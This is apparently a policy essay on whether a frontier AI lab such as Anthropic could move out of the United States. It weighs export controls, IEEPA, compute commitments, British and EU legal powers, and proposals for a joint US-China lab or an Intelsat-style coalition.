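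Later that month Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, asked the European Commission and EU countries to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the European Union. He suggested offering it legal certainty, access to the European market and capital. Mediafax's *Austria vrea să aducă în Europa una dintre cele mai puternice companii* reports that his letter did not explain how Anthropic would operate there. The US government lifted the directive two days after the letter became public, which removed the most urgent reason for his proposal.

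Anthropic expanded abroad but kept its headquarters in San Francisco. It planned London office space for 800 people, four times its British staff, according to The National's *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. In October it opened an office in Singapore and agreed with the government there to exchange methods of testing models and responding to incidents, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*. In November it listed its shares on Nasdaq.

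### What would have to move

Anthropic may have had little choice but to stay in the United States. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Anders Woodruff of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier lab from leaving and probably would. He has in mind a lab that wants to escape the US government's power. Such a lab would need to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including the model weights. If it kept renting American data centres, for example, it would still have to obey American orders.

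The government could most easily stop a lab from moving its chips. Export rules already cover them, and taking a chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner stays the same. The president can tighten those rules without Congress. Smuggling would not work, because smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time and a frontier lab would need to move millions. Any cloud company, bank or shipping firm that helped would also be breaking the law. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan, so the government would almost certainly hear of it.

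The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, to stop a lab from moving its money and weights abroad. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he could freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A lab could hardly leave without such transactions, since it would have to pay a foreign landlord or transfer its weights to a foreign subsidiary. Anyone who deliberately broke the president's order could go to prison for up to 20 years.

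The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in February 2026, when it held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Woodruff answers that tariffs are taxes, whereas a ban on a transaction is the kind of restriction the law was written for. A bigger problem for his argument is the law's exemption for "information or informational materials", which he does not discuss. Two federal judges relied partly on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a lab could argue that weights are information too. But the exemption does not cover some items controlled under other export laws, so the Commerce Department might get round it by putting weights on its control list. The Biden administration listed the weights of the most capable closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration later dropped the rule.

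Even a lab with a good legal case might not survive long enough to win it. Judge Lin needed about a month to suspend the measures against Anthropic in March, which was fast for a court. Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), and it could not pay those bills if its accounts were frozen.

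### Leaving everything behind

A desperate lab could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but Woodruff thinks it would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. It would struggle to buy new chips, because chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software and would fear losing access to them. International banks would avoid the lab to protect their own access to the United States, so it might have trouble even paying salaries. If it secretly took its model weights, it would have to explain how it had produced an excellent model without a long training run.

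If Anthropic left, it would also leave behind large spending commitments. It expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade and had to pay about 80% of that whether or not it used the capacity, according to Reuters figures quoted by IBTimes UK. That comes to about $414 billion, almost 12 times the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi gives for the year to September. Much of the capacity is in the United States. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a $50 billion partnership for data centres in Texas and New York and a $35 billion agreement for another in Texas.

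A lab's people would be the hardest part of it for the government to keep. Woodruff accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that they could compete with their old labs using only what they remembered. Anthropic is a partial counterexample, since its founders left OpenAI in much this way and built a frontier lab. But they did it in the same city, with American chips and mostly American investors, and took about two years to release a product.

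### Would Washington care enough to stop it?

Woodruff gives three reasons to expect that the Trump administration would not let a lab move to Canada, even though it has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. First, chip sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the United States, while a departing lab would take some of its profits elsewhere. Second, officials can defend chip sales as a way to make other countries depend on American technology, which they could not say about losing a lab. Third, the government can stop chip sales if AI becomes more important to its security, but it cannot easily force a lab to come back.

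The last reason is weaker than it looks, because China keeps the chips it has already bought. The first two are convincing, and a lab's departure would be much worse politically than a chip sale. Woodruff compares such a departure to the arms maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic also supports him, since it showed that officials can despise a lab and still refuse to give up its models.

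Moving to an ally would probably not change the answer. The United States has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. It could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting the lab's leaders and cutting the lab off from American cloud services instead of punishing the host country. If Woodruff is right, American labs cannot credibly threaten to leave when Congress proposes to regulate them. That is good for safety if the regulation is sensible, but it gives the labs less protection against a government that abuses its power.

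### Chips, capital and a "sizeable minority"

Anton Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, written shortly after Hegseth announced the supply chain designation, also concludes that Europe could not simply take Anthropic from the United States. Its argument is more about economics than law. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online in a single American project, about 17 times the EU's entire public stock of roughly 57,000 AI chips. The comparison is rough, because the chips vary in power and the European figure excludes private data centres. But Europe could not have built enough new capacity in time, since the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" will not operate before 2028.

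The other obstacle Leicht identified was capital. Anthropic wanted to sell shares to the public before OpenAI did, and moving would have meant restarting its preparations in a smaller market. That argument mostly no longer applies, because Anthropic and some of its shareholders raised $81.3 billion in its November IPO, and OpenAI may not list until next year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). But the new shareholders bought into an American company with American data centres, and would have good reason to object if its managers abandoned either.

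Leicht also warned European politicians against making public offers. Everybody knew Anthropic could not accept, so an offer would give the company no bargaining power and force it to refuse loudly to avoid looking disloyal. Austria's letter was the kind of gesture he had advised against.

Leicht would prefer a "sizeable minority" of American labs' computing, business and government work to be in allied democracies. This would give host countries bargaining power. If Washington ordered a lab to cut off a host country, that country could shut down the lab's local data centres. Leicht thinks allies that together hosted a tenth of the world's capacity for running AI could cause a painful rise in prices by switching it off, much as members of the oil cartel OPEC have had influence with small shares of world supply. Hosts would also collect some tax from companies whose software might replace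 local workers. To attract the labs, they could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, looser copyright rules and plenty of electricity. Leicht wants hosts to work closely with Washington and present the arrangement as investment in American companies.

This is much more plausible than a sudden departure, and Anthropic has already started something similar for its own reasons. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that most of the company's data centres are in the United States, and that it is expanding its network abroad partly to depend less on the country. American voters backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots in November, according to Financial Express.

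The host country, however, would mostly have the power to stop things. France could switch off a data centre but could not make Anthropic train its next model there. An order from the US government would still bind the company wherever its machines were, and the French government would have to seize a model to keep it running against such an order. Each foreign data centre would also need a copy of the weights, which gives spies another place to steal them.

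A failed attempt to leave might be worse than none. In an earlier example, with invented numbers, moving one lab to a safer host cut the overall risk of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points, while losing the lab altogether raised it by 0.2. Suppose a blocked attempt ruins the lab, and let p be the chance that the attempt succeeds. The expected change in risk is

−0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 − p

percentage points. On these numbers the lab should try only if it has more than a 20% chance of getting out, and Woodruff's argument suggests that its chance is lower.

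### If the move succeeded

If Washington did let the lab leave with its staff, chips and models, the new host country might become a neutral broker between the United States and China, or a third competitor in the race.

The effect of moving would depend heavily on whom the lab sold to. Constantin notes that Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries from its frontier models and has lobbied for broader export controls. If it kept those policies in London, Chinese officials would have little reason to consider it neutral. To be neutral, it would have to give both superpowers similar access and let both inspect it, and each would worry about what the other was learning. The host government might also join the race, since a British prime minister with the world's best AI could easily decide that only Britain was fit to have it.

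The choice of host country affects the risk of war too. Britain has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so an attack on a lab there would be almost as dangerous as one on a lab in Virginia. Austria is neutral and has no nuclear weapons. A lab in Vienna might frighten China less, but Austria could do little to deter an attack on it.

The weights would probably be less safe, at least at first. The lab would have to copy them to new machines, hire new security staff and build a relationship with a new intelligence service, all while every major spy agency knew it was moving. Britain's GCHQ is very capable, but few other middle powers have a comparable agency. Leaving would also make the US government a potential thief, because it would badly want to know what its former lab was building, and its intelligence agencies face far fewer legal limits on spying on a foreign company abroad than on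 one in San Francisco.

Moving abroad would give the lab only limited freedom from American orders. The Pentagon could no longer threaten it as easily with the Defense Production Act, but the lab would still need chips that depend on American technology and would presumably want American customers. The US government could threaten to ban it from the US market, as it did with TikTok.

A smaller host might also find the lab hard to control. Leicht counts tax revenue as a benefit for the host, but a government that paid its pensions partly from one company's taxes would hesitate to shut down that company's best system. The United States has this problem too, but less severely, because it has several frontier labs and a much larger economy.

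### Britain as a host

A lab that moved to Britain to avoid helping with surveillance would still be under a government with broad surveillance powers. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British intelligence agencies intercept communications in bulk, mainly those of people abroad, and examine large sets of personal data. Ministers can also issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a communications company to maintain a way for the authorities to access its users' data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it.

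The government reportedly gave Apple such a notice in early 2025, demanding access to encrypted files. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users instead of building a way in. The Act's definition of a communications company is broad enough that it might cover an AI lab with a popular chatbot, though this is unclear. If British agencies also asked for "all lawful uses" of Claude, the law would allow much of what Anthropic refused to do for the Pentagon.

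Britain has much weaker powers over dangerous models. No statute requires a lab to test a frontier model before releasing it, and the AI Security Institute tests models only with their developers' agreement. In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations and requisition property with or without compensation. Parliament can reject the regulations, which lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid pandemic, but they could give ministers control of a data centre faster than passing an ordinary law would.

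British courts can review ministers' decisions but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament as unconstitutional. A government with a loyal majority could therefore pass a law ordering the lab to remove its restrictions. The lab might also find it hard to leave again, because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block foreign takeovers of AI companies and some transfers of technology.

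### The European Union as a host

The EU has much stronger powers over models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to have a model restricted or recalled, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about $1 billion for a company with revenue of $35 billion).

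These rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market, so Anthropic does not have to move to Europe for them to apply. But the Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and request access to models, has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Constantin. Officials could enforce their demands much more easily if the lab's staff and computers were in the EU, and this is the best safety argument for moving there. The argument is weaker for a model that a lab keeps to itself, since most of the duties begin when a developer puts its model on the market. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for defence or national security.

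Surveillance powers belong mostly to EU member states, so it would matter which one hosted the lab. A 2015 French law lets intelligence agencies run algorithms over communications data to look for signs of terrorism. Hungary passed a law in 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including Pride marches. European courts can overrule national governments, but they often take years to do so.

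| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government stop a model's release? | It has no general power, but can cut off foreigners | It has no general power | Yes, on the European market |
| Who can demand secret access to users' data? | Federal agencies | Ministers, with a judicial commissioner's approval | National authorities, under varying laws |
| What can it do to a lab's property in an emergency? | Freeze it under IEEPA | Requisition it under temporary regulations | Mostly a matter for each member state |
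| Can courts strike down a law that authorises abuse? | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who worries most about loss of control should probably prefer the EU to Britain as a host, because the EU can require tests and withdraw a model. The EU also divides power more, since the Commission regulates models but has no army or police force to seize a lab. That division could be a serious weakness if a system had to be shut down within hours.

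### A lab shared with China

If a lab moved abroad, some other country would still worry about what the new host government would do. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the United States and China own the best lab together.

They consider AI disarmament hopeless because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals. But a model's owner, unlike a missile's, can copy it almost for free. If the leader in the race shared its best model, the other country would catch up immediately, and neither would have a decisive advantage.

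A promise to share would not be credible, because each country could hide its best model and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and making the merged lab the best in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into the lab, which would hire the top researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models about equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

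The joint lab is attractive for safety because a country that doesn't expect to lose doesn't have to cut safety work to keep up, and the lab can pause without letting a rival overtake it. But the plan does not fully solve the problem of credibility, because either country could use what its researchers had learned at the joint lab in a secret project at home. That project would start from the joint lab's work, so it would need only a small improvement to be ahead. The joint lab would make cheating harder by employing most of the best people, but the two governments would still need inspectors to look for hidden data centres.

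The equal split of computing power may be an even greater obstacle. Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much as China. At that ratio, the United States would have to hand over about 45% of its computing power. A president who believes the country is winning seems unlikely to agree to that. The president would also have to rewrite the export rules, which the government briefly used to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models.

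Goldstein and Salib do not say where the joint lab would be. Each country would want the machines in its own territory, and splitting them between two sites would make it easier for either government to seize its half and continue alone. The joint lab would also do little to prevent repression, because it would preserve the balance of power between Washington and Beijing while giving each government an equally powerful AI to use on its own people.

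### An Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a coalition without China, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would lead a project with allied democracies, including some that supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would stop anyone on their territory from training comparable systems outside the project. The proposal is close to the coalition in Forethought's note on world government.

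Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States gave up some of its control. At first an American company, Comsat, managed the system and held about 61% of the votes. The other members accepted this because the arrangement was temporary and its terms could be renegotiated. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973 and limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. The United States got a worldwide network quickly, and its partners gained influence as they used the network more.

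The United States gave up less with these concessions, however, than it would with AGI. A satellite network could not help its manager overpower the other members, so the United States had little to gain from breaking its promise to renegotiate. A country that hosted an AGI in its data centre might gain a great deal from breaking such a promise. The partners could protect themselves by dividing the keys that decrypt the weights, so that no country could start the model alone. But the weights have to be decrypted while the model runs, and the host country could seize them then.

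The other weakness of MacAskill's coalition is that China would not be in it. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no harm, but a rival AGI project could mean a race. The coalition is easier to imagine than a merger with DeepSeek, but the Chinese government might see it as much like an American project with more members.
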